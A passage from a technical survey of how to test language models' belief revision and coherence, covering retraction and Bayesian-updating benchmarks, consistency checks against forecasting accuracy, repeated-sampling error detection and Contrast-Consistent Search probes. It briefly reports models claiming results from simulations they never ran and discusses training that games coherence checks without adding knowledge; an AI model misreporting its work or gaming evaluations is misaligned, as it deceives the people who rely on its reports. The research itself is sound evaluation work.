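Writing a reason helped in most cases, but on the candidate task the models still got a quarter of the unchanged cases wrong. In some of the written reasons, the model left out the candidate that had lost priority and compared only the other two. This might be a misreading more than a failure of revision, because a bare instruction to withdraw "B has priority" could suggest that B is no longer a candidate. But when Park and colleagues told five of the models to consider the remaining evidence, accuracy on these cases rose by only 8.6 points, from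 54.9 percent. Training on the task itself worked much better, raising Qwen3 14B's accuracy from 17 to almost 100 percent, but average gains on unchanged cases in the other datasets were only 2 to 6 points.

The low scores on FOLIO and ProofWriter are partly due to the models' weak logical reasoning. The models got many of the initial questions wrong, and the study marks the later answer against the correct one even if the earlier answer was wrong.

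The correct answers come from deleting the withdrawn sentence from the premises and working out what follows from the rest. This is contraction on a belief base, which records which beliefs support others. AGM contraction on a belief set would also permit other answers, because it treats "B should be chosen" as a belief like any other. An agent might keep that belief after losing the one about priority, even if B didn't have the highest score.

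A tester could do without an answer key by asking the same question twice, once after withdrawing a premise and once in a fresh session that contains only the remaining premises. The two answers should match. This would separate poor revision from poor logic, since a model that reasons badly in the same way both times would pass.

Other benchmarks extend the idea to longer exchanges. *ReviseQA* (Helwe, AlRashed and Orabona) tests logical reasoning over several turns in which the user retracts some information and adds more. *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (2026) points out that a model must also recognize material it should ignore, which it can't do by habitually yielding or standing firm.

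### Whether credences move by the right amount

Tests with yes-or-no answers can't detect a model that moves in the right direction but too far. For that, a tester can ask for the model's prior credence in X, the probability of the evidence E if X is true, and its probability if X is false. Bayes' rule then determines what the model should say after learning E. With a prior of 0.3 and evidence probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the answer is

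(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63.

A model that states a credence of 0.9 when its other answers imply a different value is inconsistent, whatever the facts. Atwell and colleagues compared models' stated credences with those calculated from their other answers, before adding anyone's opinion. The root-mean-square gap ranged from 0.20 for GPT-4o mini to 0.45 for Mistral 7B, which is large on a scale from 0 to 1.

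Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, used token probabilities instead of stated numbers. For two rival claims c₁ and c₂ and evidence x, Bayes' rule requires

log [P(c₁|x) / P(c₂|x)] − log [P(c₁) / P(c₂)] = log [P(x|c₁) / P(x|c₂)].

The left side is how much the model changed its belief, and the right side is how much it should have changed it. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the two over many examples.

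In one example, the text names the speaker's favourite author as either Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and the evidence is the speaker's remark that they prefer reading social observers. Suppose a model at first finds Shakespeare four times as likely as Austen, but finds the remark six times as likely from an Austen reader. The odds of Shakespeare over Austen should fall from 4:1 to 4:6. If these are the only two candidates, Austen's probability should rise from 20 to 60 percent. If the model's log odds moved only half as far as they should, Austen's probability would rise to just 38 percent.

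If a model always revised its beliefs by exactly half as much as the theory requires, its correlation coefficient would still be 1, so the coefficient doesn't show whether a model moves far enough. Every model Imran and colleagues tested moved too little. For the ten models whose figures they list, the typical step was 30 to 48 percent of the correct one. The coefficients rose steadily with model size, from 0.48 for a small GPT-2 to 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model with 15 billion parameters.

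All of these models were only pre-trained, and Hofweber and colleagues hold that such models have no beliefs. The task also concerns what an imagined speaker will write next, and a model could be good at inferring this without having any opinion of its own about the subject.

### Twenty questions

Filbry and colleagues tested chat models in a game of twenty questions about 40 animals. The model asks yes-or-no questions, keeps a list of candidates and rates how well each one fits all the answers so far. The researchers also get the model's own estimate of how likely each answer would be for each animal. Multiplying these estimates gives the credences the model ought to have.

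Suppose the candidates are a cat, a penguin and a salmon, and the answers are that the animal swims and has no feathers. The model puts the probability of a "yes" to swimming at 0.1 for the cat, 0.9 for the penguin and 1 for the salmon, and the probability of a "no" to feathers at 1, 0.1 and 1. The products are 0.1, 0.09 and 1, so if the model started from equal credences, it should now give the cat 8 percent, the penguin 8 percent and the salmon 84 percent. If it gives the penguin 40 percent, it is inconsistent, and we can tell this from its own probabilities without knowing any facts about the animals.

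Without reasoning, all five models strayed far from these credences after a few questions, and the probability they gave to the right animal ended more than 30 points below that of a program that updated correctly. Reasoning greatly reduced the gap for the three models that had a reasoning mode, and the best of them, Gemma 4 31B, stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

Multiplying the estimates assumes that the answers are independent for a given animal. If one of the model's questions is whether the animal swims and the next is whether it can move through water, the second answer adds almost no information. A model would therefore pass if it counted the same evidence twice and look inconsistent if it accounted for the overlap.

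In their other test, the researchers invented proteins and experiments, told the model all the relevant probabilities, and calculated the correct credences so they could check the model's answers. Reasoning models gave almost exactly the correct credences when a formula was available. In a harder version that required simulation, models set up the problem correctly but sometimes reported results from simulations they hadn't run. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could execute code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the ideal program. So a good part of what looks like irrational updating is difficulty with arithmetic.

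### Over-reaction and under-reaction

A rational agent can't expect its credence to drift in a predictable direction, so testers can also check a model for predictable drift without an answer key. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B repeatedly answer the same multiple-choice question with its earlier answers in view. Its average probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Showing it five separately sampled answers at the start removed most of the drift.

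Stable averages are a weak requirement, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. For example, an urn starts with one red and one blue ball, and someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. Before the first draw, the expected share of red balls at any later time is one half, yet a particular urn may end up almost entirely red. A model could similarly become confident in an answer merely because it happened to give that answer early on.

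*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) uses two measures on reasoning models that choose experiments. The first is the slope of a line relating each change in belief to the belief before it. The slope should be zero. If it is negative, high credences tend to fall and low ones to rise, as they would if the model were discarding its earlier opinion. The second compares how much beliefs move with how much uncertainty they remove. For example, a credence that goes from 0.5 to 0.8 and back to 0.5 has moved without reducing uncertainty overall. This can happen to a rational agent occasionally, but not on average.

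By these measures, the models over-reacted to new data, inferring more from it than a rational agent would, and the first update overwrote most of what they had believed. Imran and colleagues found that pre-trained models under-react, and *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) describes under-reaction that develops over long games. The studies use different models and different definitions of credence, so their results don't necessarily conflict, but they make it unlikely that one simple correction would fix every model.

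Sobotka and colleagues also found that the models' internal representations gave extra weight to the first and the most recent moves in a game. When observations are independent given the hypotheses, Bayes' rule gives the same result whatever their order, so a tester can look for this fault by shuffling the evidence.

### When a coherent update is the worse one

In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) compared several ways for a model to take in evidence. Some gave nearly exact Bayesian updates, while others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb and often did better on the tasks that followed. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is wrong, so calculating exactly from it gives poor results.

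A model that overestimates the strength of evidence can get closer to the truth by updating less than Bayes' rule requires. Suppose a patient has a 10 percent chance of a disease, and a model estimates that a symptom is ten times as likely with the disease as without it. Bayes' rule then gives a 53 percent chance of disease. If the symptom is really only twice as likely, the right answer is 18 percent. A model that moved half as far on the log-odds scale would reach 26 percent, which violates Bayes' rule but is much closer to the right answer. In Filbry and colleagues' protein task, the model received the correct probabilities, so there was no such error for a rule of thumb to offset.

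A model may also fail to act on its credences. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, treat this as a separate problem from incoherent updating. Sobotka and colleagues measured this failure by training probes to read hidden features of a game, such as an opponent's strategy, from the model's internal numbers. Acting optimally on what the probes found would have improved the payoff in about 95 percent of games. The probes needed the true values for training, so this method isn't free of ground truth. But the result suggests that testers should ask for decisions as well as opinions, because a model can say it accepts a report, as Success requires, and then act as if it had never received it.

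### Editing a model's weights

All of these tests change a model's beliefs by adding text to its context. Developers can also edit the model's weights so that it gives the updated answer in every conversation, for example after a country changes prime minister. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) argues that this editing is a form of belief revision and has the same unsolved problems. The paper lists 12 open challenges in defining the task, building benchmarks for it, and determining whether language models have editable beliefs at all.

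One challenge is that new information may be compatible with several states of the world without favouring any of them, as in Parikh's example of the two countries. A benchmark that required one particular answer there would be arbitrary. The paper proposes a partly synthetic setting that allows more formal evaluation.

When a new fact is edited into a model, the model cannot reject it, so the Success postulate shows only whether the edit worked. The harder requirements are that the model accept the fact's consequences, reflect the fact in its answers however a question is worded, and keep its unrelated beliefs. Editing does help testers in one way, because the new belief should appear in every fresh session, which makes a contradiction between sessions harder to excuse as a difference between conversations.

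### Which rules the tests cover

Some of these tests need a gold answer, meaning a correct answer fixed in advance. The tester can often calculate it from invented premises, which is easier than establishing a fact about the world, but such a test still can't be applied to questions whose answers nobody knows. The last three rules in the table are not among the AGM or Darwiche-Pearl postulates.

| Rule | What it demands | Tests | Gold answer needed? | What remains untested |
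|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closure | Accept what follows from the new beliefs | Logic tasks in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, in part | Yes, calculated from premises | Consequences of the model's own beliefs after a report |
| Success | Believe the news | *AGM-Bench*; Atwell and colleagues measure excessive deference | No, but the tester must know whether the source deserves trust | Whether a model yields to good sources and resists bad ones |
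| Inclusion | Add nothing beyond the old beliefs, the news and their consequences | *AGM-Bench*, glossed as minimal change | Not in principle | The original postulate, separately from forgetting |
| Vacuity | Keep every belief if the news is compatible | *AGM-Bench* | Not in principle | Beliefs about the real world |
| Consistency | Avoid contradiction after the news | *AGM-Bench* | No | Conflicts that involve many answers |
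| Extensionality | Respond alike to equivalent news | *AGM-Bench* | No | Reworded reports on real topics |
| Superexpansion and Subexpansion | Fit responses to A together with responses to "A and B" | None of these | No | Everything |
| Darwiche-Pearl postulates | Revise in an orderly way over several reports | *AGM-Bench* | Not in principle | Long, ordinary conversations |
| Relevance | Keep unrelated beliefs | *AGM-Bench*, as Preservation | No, but the tester must know what is unrelated | Connections that the model itself believes in |
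| Contraction on a belief base | Give up only what has lost its support | *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* | Yes, calculated from premises | Comparison with a fresh session, which needs no gold answer |
| Conditionalization | Move credences by the right amount | Imran and colleagues; Atwell and colleagues; Filbry and colleagues | No, except in the protein task | Current leading models on open questions |

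## Whether coherent answers are more often true

A model can follow the rules for revising beliefs and still believe false things, so a tester needs evidence that coherent answers are more often true. Nearly all of this evidence concerns fixed answers rather than revisions. Researchers score a model's answers for coherence, then check them against the correct answers to see whether the more coherent ones are more often right.

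Coherence could help a tester in three ways:

- It could rank models, if the more coherent ones are usually more accurate.
- It could flag single answers, if a model's inconsistent answers are wrong more often than its consistent ones.
- It could certify answers, if one that passes every check is almost sure to be right.

Evidence for one of these uses may not support another. More coherent models could be more accurate on average even if, within each model, the answers that fail checks were no more likely to be false than the rest.

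### The ten checks

The main evidence on ranking is a 2024 study by Paleka and colleagues. They took 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and had a language model write 1,000 more from news articles. All the questions were about events in the spring and summer of 2024, after the models' training data ended. From these questions they built 500 sets of related questions for each of ten checks. They tested eight models that developers have since replaced, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1-preview and three sizes of Llama 3.1. They tested some of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning.

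To measure a violation, Paleka and colleagues treat the model's forecasts as prices in an imaginary market. A trader who moves a price from p to p′ earns log p′ − log p if the event happens, and log(1 − p′) − log(1 − p) if it doesn't. The arbitrage metric is the largest profit the trader can guarantee by moving the prices. If a model gives an event probability a and its negation probability b, the metric is

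V(a, b) = −2 log(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

For forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6, the score is −2 log(√0.20 + √0.30), or about 0.01. The trader earns this amount by lowering the prices to about 0.45 and 0.55, which add up to 1. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed when its score is at least this high. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss a total of 1 by 0.1, but their score is about 0.057, because the logarithm gives the same gap more weight near certainty.

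For each check, the table gives the correlation between a forecaster's average violation and its Brier score. F stands for the forecast. A positive correlation means the less coherent forecasters were less accurate.

| Check | What coherent forecasts satisfy | Forecasting sites | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | F(P) + F(not-P) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | F(P) = F(Q), if P and Q are equivalent | 0.57 | 0.13 |
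| Consequence | F(P) ≤ F(Q), if P entails Q | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And-or | F(P) + F(Q) = F(P or Q) + F(P and Q) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| And | F(P and Q) is at most the smaller of F(P) and F(Q), and at least F(P) + F(Q) − 1 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | F(P or Q) is at least the larger of F(P) and F(Q), and at most F(P) + F(Q) | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| But | F(P or Q) = F(P) + F(Q but not P) | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | F(P) × F(Q given P) = F(P and Q) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
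| Double conditional | F(P) × F(Q given P) × F(R given P and Q) = F(P and Q and R) | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | F(P) = F(P given Q) × F(Q) + F(P given not-Q) × F(not-Q) | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten together | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional checks tracked accuracy well on both sets of questions, but the simplest check, negation, did not. On the news questions, forecasters that contradicted themselves more about an event and its negation were, if anything, more accurate. This may be because a forecaster can pass the negation check, but not the conditional checks, by giving probabilities near 0.5.

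The correlations also depend on the metric. Paleka and colleagues also compared the forecasts with those of a simulator that estimates probabilities by counting outcomes, and expressed each violation in standard deviations. With this metric, the overall correlations rose to 0.85 and 0.66, and the correlation for expected evidence on the forecasting-site questions rose from 0.20 to 0.77.

### Coherence or general ability

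Stronger models may be better at both probability and forecasting, in which case an ordinary exam could rank them just as well. Paleka and colleagues tested this with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. The correlation between a model's error rate on MMLU's college-level questions and its Brier score was 0.55 for the forecasting-site questions and 0.38 for the news questions. The correlations for all ten checks combined were only slightly higher, at 0.62 and 0.49.

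The conditional check beat the exam by a wide margin, but it stands out partly because it was among the best of ten results, and the best of ten is usually partly due to luck. It scored high on both sets of questions, which makes luck a less likely explanation, though the same forecasters answered both sets.

The small number of forecasters is a more serious limit. With a dozen independent forecasters, a measured correlation of 0.6 would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.87. These forecasters weren't independent, since several shared a model. On the other hand, Paleka and colleagues left out all forecasters that did worse than random guessing, and including them would probably have made the correlation look stronger.

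Training that rewards only accuracy can also improve coherence. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Chandak and colleagues, who trained a model on the outcomes of forecasting questions and found that its consistency violations on Paleka and colleagues' benchmark fell. This suggests that the link between accuracy and coherence doesn't come only from the choice of models, but it doesn't show that a tester could infer accuracy from coherence. The reverse effect is weaker. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to make them more consistent, its accuracy did not reliably improve.

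### Newer models

In 2026, Andrews and Sarkar found a closer match between coherence and accuracy. They ranked 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on coherence, measured by the guaranteed profit from betting against their forecasts of next-day stock returns, and on accuracy, measured by Brier score. The rank correlation was 0.91.

The models differed far more in coherence than in accuracy. The guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 to 0.199 per dollar staked, a factor of about 100, while the Brier scores all lay between 0.197 and 0.216. Of the 105 pairs of models, Andrews and Sarkar could tell 101 apart by coherence and only 32 by accuracy. A tester with few resolved questions might therefore get a clearer ranking from coherence, but that ranking may not match the models' order by accuracy.

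Daily stock returns are a favorable case, however, because almost nobody can predict them. If returns followed a bell curve, a forecaster who knew only its shape would expect a Brier score of about 0.205 on these questions. The models' scores cluster around that figure, so the test mostly measures whether a model can state base rates without distorting them. A model that distorts them will tend to be both incoherent and inaccurate. On questions where knowledge improves forecasts, such as those about elections or wars, a model could state coherent probabilities and still know very little.

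Several of the models may also have seen the returns in their training data. A model that had memorized an outcome would be both coherent and accurate, which would inflate the correlation. The narrow range of Brier scores suggests this had little effect.

Andrews and Sarkar also asked GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent of the 15 models, about single trading days two, five and ten years ahead. Its incoherence was three to four times as high as for the next day. Testers most want a substitute for ground truth on such long-range questions, but nobody yet knows whether coherence is linked to accuracy there. Andrews and Sarkar also have not shown that the ranking would stay the same with a different prompt. Adding an irrelevant remark to the question could increase GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence tenfold.

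A check also can't rank models that all pass it. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), most models did very well on two simple checks, for outcomes that exclude each other and for outcomes that imply each other. By contrast, o1-mini failed the negation check on more than half of Paleka and colleagues' question sets. Testers will need harder checks as models improve, and a harder check may not track accuracy even if an easier one did.

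### From ranking models to flagging answers

These correlations compare forecasters' averages, so they don't show whether a given model's most inconsistent answers are also its worst. An early study of this found almost no connection. In *Measuring Reliability of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency*, Raj, Rosati and Majumdar (2022) reworded questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark whose questions invite popular misconceptions. They scored how well a small model's answers to the different wordings agreed in meaning. The correlations between agreement and accuracy ranged from −0.25 to −0.09.

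TruthfulQA is a hard case for coherence, because a model that has learned a popular misconception tends to repeat it however the question is worded. The accuracy scores were also crude. They came from two automatic comparisons with reference answers, and the two correlated at only 0.48.

The same experiment shows that a tester can easily raise consistency without improving accuracy. The model's answers matched in meaning 38 percent of the time when Raj and colleagues had the software always pick the most probable token, compared with 14 percent when it picked tokens at random. Accuracy was lower when it always picked the most probable token, at 35 compared with 40 on one of the two measures.

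### Detection by repeated sampling

Most later work on flagging answers repeats the same question instead of rewording it. The idea is that a model that knows the answer will keep giving it, while one that is guessing will guess differently each time. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, measures how much the answers vary in meaning. A program samples several answers and groups those that entail one another. If a share s of the answers falls into each group, the entropy is

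H = −Σ s log s,

summed over the groups.

Suppose a tester asks a model for the capital of Australia ten times and gets Canberra six times, Sydney three times and Melbourne once. The entropy is −(0.6 log 0.6 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.1 log 0.1), or about 0.90. The entropy is 0 if all ten answers are Canberra, and also if all ten are Sydney.

Researchers usually score such detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5.

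By this measure, repetition works fairly well on ordinary factual questions. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) asked a Qwen reasoning model 1,500 short factual questions, 16 times each, and measured its confidence in an answer as the share of samples that agreed with it. The AUROC was 0.825, compared with 0.559 when they asked the model to state how confident it was.

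Yet the model's stated confidence looked more coherent than its confidence measured by repeated sampling. Matta and colleagues asked the model two-step questions, such as where the author of *Dracula* was born, and then gave it the answer to the first step and asked only where Bram Stoker was born. Confidence shouldn't be higher on the full question than on its easier part. Stated confidence broke this rule on 4.9 percent of questions, compared with 31 percent for confidence from repeated sampling.

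Stated confidence passed because it was nearly always close to 1, so it rarely differed between questions. A tester who chose the measure with fewer violations would have picked the one that was barely better than chance at finding errors. Chance probably accounts for some of the 31 percent, though. If the true rate of agreement were 80 percent for both the full question and its part, estimates from 16 samples of each would break the rule about four times in ten.

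### Errors that repetition cannot expose

A self-consistent error is a wrong answer that a model repeats every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected such errors from four models on science and trivia questions. They compared each model's most probable answer with 15 randomly sampled answers, and counted an error as self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing.

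For Llama 3.1 8B on the science questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 on inconsistent errors and 0.46 on self-consistent ones, which is worse than chance. Across all four models and both sets of questions, its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors and from 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones.

The low scores follow largely from the definition. If all the answers to a question mean the same thing, their entropy is zero or close to it, and hardly any right answer can have lower entropy. The definition doesn't determine how common these errors are. Tan and colleagues tested nine models of different sizes and found that inconsistent errors were much rarer in larger models, while self-consistent errors were about as frequent or slightly more so.

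If that trend continues, repetition will catch a shrinking share of errors. Suppose a small model gets 200 of 1,000 questions wrong and gives the same wrong answer every time on 60 of them. Repetition can expose at most 140 errors, or 70 percent. If a larger model gets only 80 questions wrong but still gives the same wrong answer every time on 60 of them, repetition can expose at most 20 errors, or 25 percent. The largest model in the study had 72 billion parameters and dates from 2024, so it is uncertain whether the trend still holds for today's leading models.

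Rewording the question exposes some self-consistent errors. *SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports that ChatGPT repeatedly denied that 3691 is prime, usually saying that 7 and 13 divide it, but correctly said yes when asked whether its only factors are itself and one. On two sets of open-ended questions, comparing answers across rewordings and across models raised the AUROC from about 0.74 to 0.88 and from about 0.71 to 0.77. The method's AUROC on prime numbers was 0.99 or just below, but every number in that test was prime, so a program that flagged each "no" would also have had a perfect score.

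A second model can also help. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors. Answers from different companies' models are therefore more independent of each other than repeated answers from one model. The figure somewhat overstates the benefit of adding a second model, because Llama was much larger and probably knew more of the answers. When the two models disagree, the tester still has to find out which one is right.

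Asking related questions can reveal errors that repeating the same question misses, even when the model's answers hardly vary between runs. In Andrews and Sarkar's experiment, 95 percent of GPT-OSS-120B's answers were identical in all five runs, yet its forecasts for overlapping events contradicted one another. Averaging the runs removed little of the incoherence.

### How reasoning affects agreement

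Most leading models now reason at length before they answer, which could spread their errors across many wrong answers or concentrate them on a few. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested this with two Qwen3 models, of 8 and 32 billion parameters. Users can switch these models' reasoning on or off without changing the weights, whereas separate reasoning and non-reasoning models usually also differ in their training. The full study has 74,944 samples, eight per question on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and general knowledge. Half come from the two Qwen3 models and the rest from four others.

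The collision index is the probability that two wrong answers to the same question, drawn at random from the samples, are the same. If n samples are wrong and nₐ of them give the particular wrong answer a, then

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1)),

summed over the wrong answers.

Suppose a model answers a question eight times and is right three times. If four of its five wrong answers are the same, the index is (4 × 3)/(5 × 4) = 0.6. If only two of the five match, it is (2 × 1)/(5 × 4) = 0.1. The model is right equally often in both cases, but a tester who takes the most common answer gets a wrong one in the first, by four votes to three, and the right one in the second, by three to two.

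The index was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons (two models on five benchmarks), with a median increase of 0.13. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, for example, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model, and the number of distinct answers fell from 522 to 339. Models get fewer questions wrong with reasoning on, and the ones they still get wrong might be unusually likely to attract a common mistake. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only questions that the model got wrong at least twice in each mode. Nine comparisons had enough such questions, and the index was higher with reasoning on in all nine. Several of the individual differences could be due to chance, so the evidence is their consistent direction across comparisons.

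Reasoning also made errors rarer, which roughly offset this effect. Averaged over the ten comparisons, the models got at least half their usable samples right on 63 percent of questions with reasoning off and 86 percent with reasoning on. Concentrated errors affect a majority vote much less when most samples are right. On the mathematics problems, voting removed about a quarter of the remaining errors for both reasoning and non-reasoning models.

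Low agreement was still a useful warning sign with reasoning on, though a slightly weaker one. For the smaller model, the AUROC of agreement fell from 0.95 to 0.92 on the mathematics problems and from 0.87 to 0.81 on the other benchmarks. So the evidence supports using disagreement to decide which answers to check first. A tester who does this will still miss many errors, probably the ones the model repeats most consistently.

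### Why passing is not a certificate

To certify an answer, a tester needs to know how often answers that pass are wrong. Suppose the larger model in the example repeats 900 of its 920 right answers every time, and 60 of its 80 wrong ones. Of the 960 answers that pass, 60 are wrong, or about 6 percent. That is slightly below the 8 percent error rate for all its answers, but the tester couldn't calculate either figure without an answer key.

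The error rate among consistent answers can be much higher on hard questions. Althoubi cites an audit by Kaihua Ding in which GPT-4.1 was wrong 48 percent of the time on graduate-level science questions when more than 80 percent of its answers agreed. The figure is approximate because the data came from students' separate runs and nobody recorded the exact version of the model. The questions were multiple-choice, and some of the agreement was on an option's position rather than its content. Shuffling the options cut the accuracy of the majority answer from 50 to 29 percent.

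Consistent answers to logically related questions aren't necessarily more accurate than inconsistent ones. In an experiment with GPT-5.1, Yuan and colleagues used two simple methods to make forecasts consistent, each of which removed every violation of the rules they checked. Moving the forecasts to the nearest consistent set improved the Brier score, a measure of forecast accuracy, by 2.8 percent, while asking a language model to reconcile them made it 4 percent worse.

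## Whether the test survives when a model is trained, or has reason, to pass it

Nearly all the evidence that coherence correlates with accuracy comes from models that nobody had trained to be coherent. In such models, both probably reflect general ability. But if a developer rewards coherence, training can raise the score without adding knowledge. Goodhart's law describes this problem: a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it a target. Paleka and colleagues, who found correlations between their arbitrage metric and accuracy, warn that a model in training could exploit their checks in this way.

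Suppose a model gives 0.7 to P and 0.5 to not-P, and 0.7 is the right probability for P. Learning more about the subject would change the second forecast to 0.3. Subtracting 0.1 from each forecast would instead give 0.6 and 0.4. Both pairs sum to 1 and get a perfect score on the negation check, so training on that check would not favor the accurate pair.

### Correcting forecasts against one another

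Paleka and colleagues tried a mild version of this with ArbitrageForecaster, a program that wraps around an existing forecaster without retraining it. To answer a question, the program:

1. generates logically related questions, such as the negation of the original;
2. asks the base forecaster for a probability for each one separately;
3. finds the coherent probabilities that a trader would use to extract the largest guaranteed profit from the base forecasts;
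4. returns the corrected probability for the original question.

For an event with probability a and a negation with probability b, the corrected forecast is

√(a(1 − b)) / (√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

If the base forecaster gives 0.9 to P and 0.3 to not-P, the program returns about 0.82 for P.

The program's answers can still be incoherent. Suppose the base forecaster gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase of it and 0.7 to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. The program corrects the first forecast against the second and returns about 0.55 for the question, and it corrects the second against the third and returns about 0.65 for the paraphrase. Running the program on its own output can reduce this difference, but with one related question per step, each round doubles the number of base forecasts, so four rounds take 16.

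Paleka and colleagues wrapped the program around GPT-4o-mini and corrected for negation, paraphrase, both together, or expected evidence. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks used for correction, and additional rounds of correction helped further. The gain was largest for negation and smallest for expected evidence. But the forecasts did not reliably improve on other checks or become more accurate.

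This is consistent with the theorem that for every incoherent set of forecasts, some coherent set scores better whatever happens, because the theorem is about the total score for the set and the program answers only one question from it. In the example, if P is true, the correction moves the forecast for P away from the truth, from 0.90 to 0.82. All the improvement is in the forecast for not-P, which falls from 0.30 to 0.18. Whether the correction helps with P depends on which base forecast was better, and the program cannot determine that.

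Since the gains didn't carry over to other checks, a tester who had kept some checks back would still have found the remaining incoherence. But the experiment was small and used a weak model, and training a model on many kinds of checks might leave less incoherence for a tester to find.

Yuan and colleagues improved coherence and accuracy together. They trained a small correcting model to minimize a roughly equal mix of the Brier score, consistency violations and distance from the original forecasts. On later questions, the corrected forecasts had a 9.3 percent better Brier score and 82 to 90 percent smaller violations. But the Brier part of the training used the outcomes of questions that had already resolved, so the model also learned from correct answers. Its input also included the original forecaster's reasoning, and without that the Brier score improved by only 2.7 percent. Averaging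 ten runs of the original forecaster improved it by 6.6 percent. The experiment shows that developers can train for coherence without losing accuracy, but not that coherence caused the gain in accuracy.

### Contrast-Consistent Search

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Collin Burns and colleagues proposed using coherence to find out what a model takes to be true. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), trains a probe on a model's internal activations without using any correct answers. It assumes that few features inside a model other than truth are consistent in the way truth is.

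For each yes-or-no question, the researcher writes two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Call them x⁺ and x⁻. The researcher runs the model on both, records its internal numbers, and subtracts the average for each group so that the probe can't simply detect which word came last. The probe then converts each set of numbers into a value p between 0 and 1. Training minimizes the following loss, summed over all the questions:

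[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The consistency term, on the left, is zero when the two values add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. With this term alone, the probe could output 0.5 for every statement and have no loss. The confidence term, on the right, prevents this by penalizing the smaller value unless it is close to zero. Values of 0.5 and 0.5 have a loss of 0 + 0.25 = 0.25, values of 0.9 and 0.2 have a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, and values of 1 and 0 have no loss.

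The loss stays the same if the probe swaps true and false throughout, so someone has to decide which end of the scale means "true". Researchers usually choose the end that makes more than half of the probe's answers correct, which means even this method needs a little ground truth.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that the loss can't single out truth. Let h be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, for example 1 if the question has an even number of letters. Now consider a probe with p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. Its loss on every question is

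[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min{h, 1 − h}² = 0 + 0 = 0.

This probe has a loss of zero, the lowest possible for a sum of squares, but its output only indicates whether the number of letters is even.

Farquhar and colleagues also prove a version for imperfect probes. Any probe can be made to follow any chosen rule by replacing both of its values p with 1 − p wherever its verdict differs from the rule's. The sum of the two values still differs from 1 by the same amount, so the consistency term doesn't change. The confidence term doesn't change either, if one uses the symmetrical version they introduce to remove a bias in the original. The argument that coherence can't pick out the actual world among many possible ones thus applies to this method in a particularly simple form.

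The theorems prove that such probes exist mathematically, but not that training will find them. A real probe computes a weighted sum of the model's activations, which may not be enough to count letters. The feature it finds depends on which features are prominent inside the model, and truth could be the most prominent.

Experiments by Farquhar and colleagues show that CCS often detects something other than the model's beliefs. They used it to classify film reviews as positive or negative with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. When they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, accuracy on the reviews fell to chance (50 percent), and many of the probes identified the added word perfectly. When they instead added the opinion of a character named Alice, the probes predicted her opinion rather than the sentiment of the review.

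In a subtler experiment, the task was to sort texts by topic. The prompt explained that Alice always gives the wrong answer about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, then gave Alice's wrong answers about companies while performing well on other topics. A tester who checked one of these probes only on films and animals would have missed the errors.

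CCS uses only the relation between a statement and its negation. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that adding more rules of logic and probability would exclude features other than truth. To predict text from the internet, a model has to represent what various political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and such belief systems can be about as coherent as the truth. The researchers admit they can't be sure their probes tracked Alice's opinion, because a probe might only have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matched the one at the end of the prompt. They also found that a standard statistical method that ignores consistency usually agreed with CCS, so the consistency term may never have contributed much, even when CCS worked.

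### Labels that predict one another

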